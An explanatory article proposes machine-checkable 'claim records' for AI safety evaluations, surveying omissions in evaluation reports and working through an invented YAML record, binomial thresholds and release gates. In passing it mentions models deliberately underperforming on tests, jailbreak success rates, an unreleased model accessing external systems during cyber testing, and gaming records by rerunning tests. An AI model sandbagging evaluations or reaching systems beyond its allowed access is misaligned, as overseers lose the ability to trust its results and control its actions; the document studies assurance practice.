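# Structured, machine-checkable claim records for AI safety evaluations

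## What a safety evaluation claims and what a claim record is

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release and then publish their conclusions, mostly as prose in long documents. Claim records are a proposed alternative. Each is a structured, versioned data file that states one safety claim, its scope, its evidence, the observations that would refute it and the decision that depends on it. A regulator, an auditor or software could then read the claim and test parts of it without having to work out what the developer meant. Claim records are not current practice, though parts of the idea have long histories in medicine and safety engineering.

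The proposal belongs to AI assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a claim about an AI system to someone who did not build it. A developer's engineers can rerun a test or ask a colleague what a number meant, but an insurer usually can't.

### From a measurement to a claim

An AI safety evaluation tests what harm an AI system could do or help a person do, or how well its safeguards hold. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. First, evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, such as helping someone break into a company's network. Second, they design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful acts, such as breaking into a simulated network. Third, they try to get the model to do those tasks. Fourth, if the model succeeds, the developer holds it back, or stops training until the developer has dealt with the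 risk.

Suppose the model gets into the simulated network on 4 of 500 attempts. That measurement alone doesn't establish the claim that "the model is safe to release in this form," partly for statistical reasons. The measured rate is 0.8%, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2% (a 95% confidence interval). This is also a rate per attempt, not per attacker. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.8% chance of success, someone who can try 100 times has about a 55% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.992^100). Whether 0.8% is reassuring therefore depends on how many tries an attacker gets, which the test result doesn't show.

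The rest of the gap consists of assumptions. Developers tend to infer that a model that fails the proxy tasks lacks the dangerous ability, and Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions this requires. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. A system that fails the proxy task must also be unable to do the real one. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, which they have not done if outsiders later find a better technique or if the model deliberately underperformed. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, but they could not see how anyone would currently justify the last two for AI systems acting on their own.

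Whether a simulated network is a good stand-in for a real one is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) separates criteria, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from constructs, which they cannot, such as intelligence. It gives policymakers three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? Its worked example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark whose scores companies often cite as proof of general reasoning ability. Whether a model is safe to release is, if anything, even harder to measure directly than whether it can reason.

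Wording alone often doesn't distinguish a safety claim from a measurement. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement in a research paper as a safety claim if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. One of its examples is "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench" (HarmBench is a public test set). This looks like a measurement, but it becomes a safety claim when it is used to justify a release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site of test results, has figures that are only measurements. It lists a 1.4% chance that one attempt at a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, will extract help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's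 GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, without a verdict on whether either figure is low enough.

### Where developers make these claims

A safety framework is a company's policy on which abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three capability areas to track. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs capability thresholds, some of which are fairly precise, with protections. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the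 policy calls for a strong argument instead of a fixed test. This is a difficulty for claim records, which depend on having such details in advance.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 goes from measurement to decision in a few lines. On chemical and biological tests, the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones, and it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used before. A reader can follow this reasoning, but the summary does not specify how much improvement on those weaknesses would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

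OpenAI's cards work in a similar way. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate pages for the evaluations behind different thresholds. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the card in which OpenAI determined that both new models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, while only Astra meets "High" for AI self-improvement. Crossing a threshold does not have to stop a release. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced the finding and the release together and tied the finding to much stronger protections.

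Risk reports are newer and cover a developer's models together, with an overall judgment of danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the closest of these documents to a list of claims. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, two of which are divided into four subclaims each. Claim 1 is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The numbering lets a critic identify exactly which sentence they dispute, such as Claim 3.2. But the claims are still prose, and their strength depends on phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which two careful readers could interpret as quite different probabilities.

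An outside review of another part of the report shows why claims should be kept separate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A single grade for the section would have hidden the difference between these two judgments.

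### Who relies on them

Developers are the first to use their own evaluations. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

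*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or the organization that runs it. An audit, as the paper uses the term, does both, with deep access to non-public information. Verification needs a specific claim, and reviewers with little access have little to work from besides the developer's text. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

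Regulators now read these documents too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues write that buyers, including companies and government agencies, want a shared assessment they can use instead of testing every model themselves, and that insurers need standardized, quantifiable risk data before they can price a policy. A rating of "low" probably doesn't give insurers that data. Some insurers exclude AI harms altogether.

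### The parts of a claim record

Every claim record would follow a schema, which defines the fields a record must have and the values they may take. Many of those fields would appear in any test report, but four parts are distinctive. An invented record for the simulated break-in shows them. Its claim is that a lone user with one account is unlikely to break into a defended company network with the model's help, and its evidence is the result of 4 in 500.

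| Part | What the developer states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model version, safeguards, tools, users and conditions to which the claim applies | Model X, release 3, standard misuse filter on; general users; the developer suspends an account after five attempts |
| Version | Which edition of the record this is, and what changed | Edition 1.1; replaces 1.0 after an update to the filter |
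| Falsifiers | Observations, named in advance, that would require the developer to withdraw or narrow the claim | An outside tester succeeds on 2% or more of at least 500 attempts; or a user finds a way around the five-attempt limit |
| Gate | The rule that ties a decision to the current state of the claim | The developer offers the model to the public only while the claim stands |

The claim depends heavily on its scope. With five tries instead of 100, the attacker's chance of at least one success drops from about 55% to about 4%. Without a limit on tries, the same 500 attempts no longer support the claim. Scope also matters for real releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model under two names. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, has more permissive ones. So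 "The model refuses such requests" could be true of Fable and false of Mythos.

Versions matter because developers revise their claims. In that same card, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. System cards already have a form of versioning. For example, OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated change log for GPT-6 Astra, and its September 22 entry records that the company had updated some alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Readers have to trust whoever keeps such a log, but a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes, lets them check for themselves whether a file has changed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company policies, lists a hash beginning 1ad187 for the June 2 version of OpenAI's safety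 standards page and one beginning e3ad32 for the August 19 version. Readers can tell from the hashes that the two files differ, but they need other evidence to learn how they differ or whether either is accurate.

Falsifiers are the least familiar part, at least in AI reporting. The closest equivalent is a table in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), a proposal for publication records. The table lists each of the paper's own claims with its current support and its "direct falsifier or open gate". For instance, the claim that a fixed set of test cases supports a limited form of safety would fail if a targeted fault passed the checks. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) recommends replacing a single overall verdict with a "claim ledger", which lists each headline claim next to the nearest case that the evidence does not support. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues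 want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and want those findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask only that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list their safety claims, with the scope of each and the materials a reader would need to evaluate it.

The gate makes a record part of a decision rather than only a description. Safety frameworks already contain such rules in prose, and someone at the company has to judge whether the condition holds. With a gate in the record, software could monitor at least some of the conditions and raise an alarm or block a release when one fails.

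### Readable and checkable

Data are machine-readable if software can parse them without losing their meaning. A record with the fields `successes: 4` and `attempts: 500` qualifies. A language model can usually extract the same numbers from a PDF, but it has to infer from the surrounding text which model and safeguards were tested, and two programs may get different results.

Data are machine-checkable if software can also test stated properties of them. With `maximum_rate: 0.01` added to the record, a program can divide 4 by 500, get 0.008 and report a pass. The same data would fail a rule requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below 1%, because the upper end is about 2%. A program can apply either rule, but a person has to choose between them. That person also has to judge whether the simulated network resembles a real one, because these fields contain no information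 about construct validity.

Claim records draw on three older practices. Clinical trial registries are public databases where medical researchers record the outcomes they plan to measure in a trial before they know the results. Safety-argument notations are diagrams and templates that engineers use to set out a safety case (also called an assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in AI safety cases into types, including claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. Reproducibility tools record the code, data and settings behind a result so that another team can run it again.

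The combination would work for AI only if evaluators could publish such records and regulators, or software acting for them, could rely on the records. Publishing may be difficult because much of the evidence is confidential or a matter of expert judgment. Even if evaluators could publish the records, regulators might not be able to rely on them, because a developer can fill in every field correctly and still have run the wrong test.

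## Surveys of what AI evaluation reports leave out

A claim record would require details that AI evaluators often leave out of their reports. Several research groups have counted these omissions, either by reading reports against a checklist or by running software over large collections of results. The counts cover only public information, so they are weaker evidence about what evaluators actually did. A new format would help more with some kinds of omission than with others.

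### The settings behind a score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count. They combined test results from Every Eval Ever, a community database, with model catalogues and descriptions of benchmarks (standard test sets) that software compiled from the benchmarks' papers and repositories. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. To decide what a good report should contain, they drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and kept those that, if followed, would probably be visible in published documents. Their four main figures are counts of different things.

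| Figure | What it counts | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 50,461 result entries, each for one model, benchmark and metric | The share that lack at least one required setting: temperature or maximum output length, plus three more for tests of AI agents |
| 10.7% | 635 benchmarks | Each benchmark's score is its average over 28 documentation fields (1 if full, 0 if empty, a fraction if partly full); 10.7% is the median |
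| 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | The share for which only one party reported results |
| 51.9% | 181 groups in which several organizations reported the same model, benchmark and metric | The share in which the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum output length limits how much it can write. Anyone who wants to rerun a test needs both. This reproducibility check is lenient because an entry can pass without the random seed or the hardware, but it is also strict because the formula makes no allowance for settings that don't apply. On the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, against 16.6% for outsiders' entries.

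An empty field in the database doesn't always mean that the evaluator withheld the information. One of the paper's worked examples is a GPT-4o result from HELM, a public test suite. The database lists the HELM version as "unknown", even though the Stanford research group that reported the result also built HELM. Some of the 96.5% is probably information that was lost on its way into the database.

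The median is 10.7%, equal to three full fields out of 28, mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the software so far. A benchmark without one seems to score near the bottom whatever its authors wrote, so the figure reflects less badly on benchmark authors than it first appears. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. The highest score currently possible appears to be 93%, or 26 of 28 fields, because two fields were empty for every benchmark.

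One of those two empty fields is a link to a preregistration, a record of a study's questions, methods and pass criteria that researchers make before they know the results. The 0.0% doesn't measure how common preregistration is, although a developer of preregistration software cites it in a funding appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, as a sign that hardly anyone has adopted checkable preregistration. Neither of the two main sources that Reuel and colleagues import has a preregistration field, so the field in their records would have stayed empty unless someone filled it in by hand. Reuel and colleagues also left out decisions that evaluators make before a test, because they think separate preregistration systems should hold them. In addition, the field describes a benchmark, whereas an evaluator would normally preregister a particular test of a particular model. The true rate may well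 be close to zero.

The 98.2% probably reflects little-known models that few people had a reason to test twice. By contrast, GPT-5 had results from 19 organizations, and 41% of the 401 models with results on MMLU-Pro, a popular knowledge benchmark, had results from at least two organizations.

When organizations did report the same thing, they often disagreed, sometimes by a lot. Three organizations gave GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-5 would pass or fail a gate set at 90% depending on whose score went into the record.

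Still, 181 groups is a small sample, and some of the disagreements may be artificial. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 100-question test a difference of six answers would cross it. In samples of 200 names, the matching software correctly identified 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some of the compared scores may come from different tests. In one of the paper's examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, which might explain much of that gap. The number of disagreements also depends on the method. Reuel and colleagues report 6 models with divergent scores across organizations on MMLU-Pro in their text, while a screenshot of their tool shows 82 out of 172. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had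 divergent scores, presumably because many had no comparable metric.

Most of these benchmarks test general ability rather than safety. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks of AI agents. The low figure for safety benchmarks is mildly encouraging, but the tests that matter most for release decisions are often private and appear only in a developer's own report.

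### Safety claims and dangerous-capability tests

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a study for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 24 HELM reports and 68 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the worst ratings, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

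Mahule gives a 95%-style range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. Treating all 412 claims as independent would give almost exactly the same range, but claims from the same document tend to share an author and a style, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The ratings measure how well a reader could verify a claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. Model cards on Hugging Face come from many kinds of developers, so these percentages may not apply to the much longer system cards from the leading companies.

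After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The items cover the number and type of questions, the exact model version, active safeguards, human comparison scores and how the results led to a conclusion. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a poor test with thorough documentation could score well.

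Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent their scores to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria compared, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any report. Individual reports were much less complete. Even for their best-documented tests, Google met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and Anthropic met 11 of 23.

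Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the question format, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation to use the harder one. A field for question format would therefore have been filled in correctly, but most readers would still have missed its importance.

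Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

The study is small, and its authors also helped write STREAM. The developers published their reports before the checklist existed. Those reports are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had become more detailed over time.

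### Falsifiers and pass marks

No report stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions, which was one of seven criteria that none of the reports met. Other surveys found similar omissions.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators, on nine components, giving each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on the access and resources evaluators had and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest and how evaluators were selected. None gave obsolescence criteria, the changes (such as further training or a new use) after which the findings no longer hold. In a claim record, these criteria would belong partly in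 the scope and partly in the falsifiers.

A three-point scale is crude and 20 reports is a small sample, but a count of zero doesn't depend much on the exact boundary between "minimal" and "comprehensive".

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government program that brings together companies deploying generative AI and specialist testers, asks participants in writing to publish the thresholds they use to interpret their results. The developer behind the Manifund appeal read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and could work out the rule separating good results from bad ones in only 3. Only one of the 29 gave an explicit numeric threshold.

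That developer sells a tool for this problem. In the appeal, the developer asks for up to $25,000 to improve falsify, software that records pass marks before a test, and the falsify product page advertises a paid service for documenting acceptance decisions. The appeal doesn't mention a second reader. But the developer published a ledger with a classification for each document, so a skeptic could check the whole count in a day or two. Until someone does, 3 of 29 is best treated as provisional. The cases are also commercial applications rather than frontier models, and the stakes for participants may be low. The AI Verify Foundation, which helps run the sandbox, tells applicants that it won't pass test results to regulators unless a participant asks it to. A company that doesn't need a regulator's approval has less reason to explain what would count as a pass.

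### Whether the missing work was done

Evaluators may have chosen thresholds, checked for conflicts and recorded their settings even when their reports don't mention it. The best evidence for this comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers scored companies in 2023 on information that was already public, the average was 37 out of 100. For the 2024 edition, they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators.

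Much of this information must have existed already. Several companies disclosed how much computing power they had used to train their models, which they presumably already knew. Others explained that they used no human labor to create training data, so they had had nothing to report earlier. At least for this kind of fact, the lack of a report was weak evidence that something had not been done.

There are similar cases in safety testing. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally but didn't publish them in the o3 report. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how results across tests would combine to change its conclusion. An assurance firm told the developer of falsify that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing begins. The developer called this the best objection so far, because it would mean the problem is smaller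 than the published record suggests.

An omission is stronger evidence that something wasn't done when it would have been easy to report and would have made the evaluator look good. Only 4 of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read stated whether anyone had reviewed the work before publication. A team whose work had been reviewed by outsiders would have had good reason to mention it, so many of the other 16 probably had no such review. This inference is uncertain, though, because one of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed blamed missing details about evaluators on time pressure and a belief that technical details were enough to show quality.

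### What a common format could fix

A shared format could most easily fix inconsistent section names. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. A shared schema would give each item one name, so software could find it.

A claim record could also catch details that evaluators have but forget or don't bother to include. Testing software could automatically record the temperature it used. The number of questions in a benchmark and the scores of human experts are often in the benchmark's own paper. Some of the variation looks like carelessness rather than policy, because the four Google documents in the Staufer sample had average scores from 0.56 to 1.44, a range that is hard to explain by a company-wide decision about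 secrecy. A checklist might be enough to catch many of these omissions without a full claim record.

However, a schema wouldn't settle which details matter. Mamirov and colleagues also scored documentation, and put xAI in a group that met about 80% of their requirements. In the same month, Wan and colleagues, who were checking for different things, gave xAI 14 out of 100, which tied it for last place.

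A format would do much less about unwillingness to disclose. Companies may withhold the prompts and tools they used to draw out a model's abilities because these are commercially valuable or could help attackers. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which can inflate scores. The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and new companies, but Wan and colleagues also list declines for six companies scored in both years, from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. They don't expect market forces to reverse the trend on many of these topics. Most rules didn't require more disclosure either. Of 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 required or recommended reporting on the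 integrity of the process, and 2 on the evaluators' access and resources.

A record can make a refusal to disclose explicit by requiring the evaluator to choose between "not done", "not applicable" and "withheld", so that a regulator at least knows what to ask next. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the material to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party.

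Falsifiers are a harder case because developers may sometimes have none to disclose. Anthropic, for example, can't yet name its decisive evaluations in advance. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, which seems a reasonable minimum. But a developer that hasn't decided what would change its mind will probably fill a required field with a vague answer or a made-up number.

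## The fields of a claim record and what software can check

A program can reject a vague answer only if the schema requires something specific. The claim in edition 1.1 of the invented record for Model X was that a lone user was "unlikely" to break into a defended company network, and no program can test "unlikely". Edition 2.0, shown here in full, has a narrower claim that includes a number.

```yaml
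# ILLUSTRATION ONLY. Model X and every value below are invented.
id: modelx-network-breakin
edition: "2.0"              # replaces 1.1
claim: With the model's help, at most 2% of attempts to break
  into the simulated company network succeed.
scope:
  model: Model X, release 3
  safeguards: standard misuse filter, version 7
  tools: command line, no internet access
  users: general users, five attempts per account
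  conditions: simulated network B, automatic defenses on
metric:
  unit: one attempt, starting from a fresh copy of the network
  success: the marked file leaves the network
  scorer: automatic file check, version 2
  attempts: 500
  successes: 4
threshold:
  maximum_rate: 0.02
  rule: one-sided 95% exact binomial upper bound
  fixed_on: 2026-09-01
evidence:
  file: attempt-log-3
  tested_on: 2026-09-14
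  hash: 7be2c9...           # shortened
  access: regulator and named auditor
assumptions:
  - The attempts are independent of one another.
  - A real network is at least as hard to enter as network B.
  - The testers drew out the model's full ability.
falsifiers:
  - An outside test within this scope has a one-sided 95%
    lower bound above 2%.
  - A user finds a repeatable way around the misuse filter.
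expires:
  - on: 2027-03-14
  - if: the model, safeguards or tools change
gate: Offer release 3 to general users only while this claim
  is supported.
issuer: the developer's internal test team
signature: a41f08...        # shortened
```

### What each field is for

The identifier and edition number let a critic dispute one exact statement. Ordinary names are too loose for this. Reuel and colleagues point out that the same model can appear as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` or `OpenAI GPT-4`, and they had to map such variants to one identifier before they could compare scores. For editions, *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* sensibly requires that one machine-readable version be authoritative, that earlier versions stay unchanged, and that tables and prose count only as copies of the authoritative version. If a press release and the record disagree, readers then know to hold the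 developer to the record.

The claim text is for people to read. A developer could write "Model X is safe against hackers" above the same numbers, and a program that checks only the numbers would still pass the record. Human reviewers should probably start with the claim text.

The scope lists what the developer tested. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, would also list prompts, permissions, memory, data sources and monitoring, because changing any of them can change what the system does. A longer list makes the claim more precise, but it also means that more changes can make the claim out of date.

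The metric has to define what counts as one attempt, and developers define this differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's from tasks with 30 tries each, and Google's from challenges with 5 to 30 tries each, depending on complexity. These denominators aren't interchangeable, and a "0%" reported without a denominator may not mean zero events.

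An older case shows that a count can look complete and still use the wrong unit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the relevant one, but nobody outside the company can calculate it from the published numbers.

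The record needs to include the threshold's value and the date the developer set it, because a developer that has already seen the results can choose a threshold that those results meet. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they set their score ranges before or after running the test. The record must also name the statistical rule, and the discussion of the 500 attempts below explains why.

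The evidence field links to the raw log and includes its hash, so an auditor can confirm that they have the same log the developer used. If the log is too sensitive to publish, the field lists who may see it. In their proposal for NeurIPS, Vishwarupe and colleagues weight a claim by who can examine its evidence. A claim gets full weight if the evidence is public, and strong but qualified weight if only confidential reviewers can examine it. If no outsider can examine the evidence, authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to justify a release.

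Assumptions are conditions that the test didn't establish. The gate depends on the assumption about real networks because the developer is using a simulation to decide on a real release. The narrow claim about network B doesn't depend on that assumption.

Falsifiers need to be set as carefully as the threshold. Under edition 1.1, an outside tester could refute the claim with at least 10 successes in 500 attempts. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would produce that many about 22% of the time, so the developer would sometimes have had to withdraw a true claim. Falsifiers can also go beyond a rerun of the same test and combine several kinds of evidence. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, a model moves up a risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as a red-team bypass rate of 40% or more, or an expert panel majority in favor of stronger safeguards.

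The expiry conditions define when the claim lapses even if nobody has refuted it, and the gate identifies the decision that depends on the claim. The issuer and signature show who vouches for the record. Srivastava would add a field for the issuer's independence, rated on a four-step scale from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. Model X's record would rank at or near the bottom of that scale.

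### Five hundred attempts

Once the developer has run the 500 attempts and counted the successes, the exact binomial bounds determine which of three states the record is in.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would occur only 5% of the time. If this bound is at most 2%, the data support the claim. The lower bound is defined the same way, but for a result this high or higher. If it is above 2%, the data contradict the claim. Otherwise, the claim is undecided.

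With 500 attempts and a true rate of exactly 2%, the developer should expect about 10 successes. It would see 4 or fewer only 2.8% of the time and 5 or fewer 6.5% of the time, so the result supports the claim only if there are 4 or fewer successes. It would see 16 or more 4.7% of the time and 15 or more 8.1% of the time, so it takes at least 16 successes to contradict the claim.

| Successes in 500 | Raw rate | Deciding bound | State | Gate using the bound | Gate using the raw rate |
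|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | upper, 1.82% | supported | open | open |
| 5 | 1.0% | upper, 2.09% | undecided | closed | open |
| 10 | 2.0% | upper, 3.37% | undecided | closed | open |
| 15 | 3.0% | lower, 1.86% | undecided | closed | closed |
| 16 | 3.2% | lower, 2.02% | contradicted | closed | closed |

The careful gate rejects five successes, even though the 1% rate is half the limit, because a model with a true rate slightly above 2% would produce a result that good about one time in 20. The difference between the gates matters more for worse models. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass the raw-rate gate about 11% of the time and the careful gate less than 0.1% of the time.

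The careful gate also rejects many good models. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass only 44% of the time. In a bigger test of 1,000 attempts, the same model would pass about 79% of the time, and 10 successes, a raw rate of 1%, would support the claim. Rerunning the 500 attempts until one batch has 4 or fewer successes does not fix the problem and is one way to game a claim record.

The choice of rule can also change whether a claim passes. Many reports use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. The upper end of that interval for 4 successes is about 2.04%, so the same data would fail. If the record said only "95% confidence", two correct programs could return different answers.

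This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, and in real tests they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that resists one prompt will probably resist others from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is how strongly results within a template correlate. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 500 attempts carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. Supporting a 2% limit takes 149 independent attempts with no successes, so by this rough estimate the claim would remain undecided even if none of the 500 attempts succeeded. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering to calculate the actual bound.

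### When the model changes

In November the developer replaces release 3 with release 4. The gate software compares the model in service with the model in the record's scope and, because they differ, marks the claim as expired for the new release. The old result is still true of release 3, but it is only weak evidence about release 4, which might be safer or more dangerous.

If the developer edits the scope to read "release 4", the signature no longer matches the file. But the developer could sign the edited file, and a program would then detect the change only if the log names the model that produced each attempt.

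So the developer runs the test again, and this time 7 of 500 attempts succeed. The upper bound is about 2.6%, so the claim is undecided and the gate closes. The new release isn't necessarily worse, because a difference between 4 and 7 could easily be chance. Comparing two models is much harder than putting a limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

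Expiring every claim after every change would be expensive for a company that updates its models often. Srivastava proposes a graded response that depends on how much the evidence relies on the changed part and how big the change is. If the evidence relies critically on that part, a patch triggers a human review, a minor change triggers a new test, and a major change invalidates the evidence immediately. If the evidence relies on it only slightly, only a major change triggers a review. If the record declares no dependencies, any change bigger than a patch triggers a new test, so a developer can't avoid retesting by leaving the field empty.

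This would save a lot of testing, but somebody has to decide what counts as a patch, and the developer has an obvious incentive to call every change a patch. Srivastava concedes that the rules don't cover small changes that add up, and suggests that each organization set its own limit. Nobody has tested the scheme on a real system. The worked example in *R-BED* is an invented refund agent, and Srivastava describes the default responses as illustrative.

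### The gate

A gate takes the states of the claims it depends on and returns a decision. Besides supported, undecided and contradicted, a claim can be expired, or missing because nobody filed a record. If *R* is the list of required claims, a strict gate is this function:

*G*(*R*) = open if every claim in *R* is supported, and closed otherwise.

A lenient gate closes only if some claim in *R* is contradicted. For a single required claim, they compare as follows.

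| State of the claim | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | open | open |
| Undecided | closed | open |
| Contradicted | closed | closed |
| Expired | closed | open |
| Missing | closed | open |

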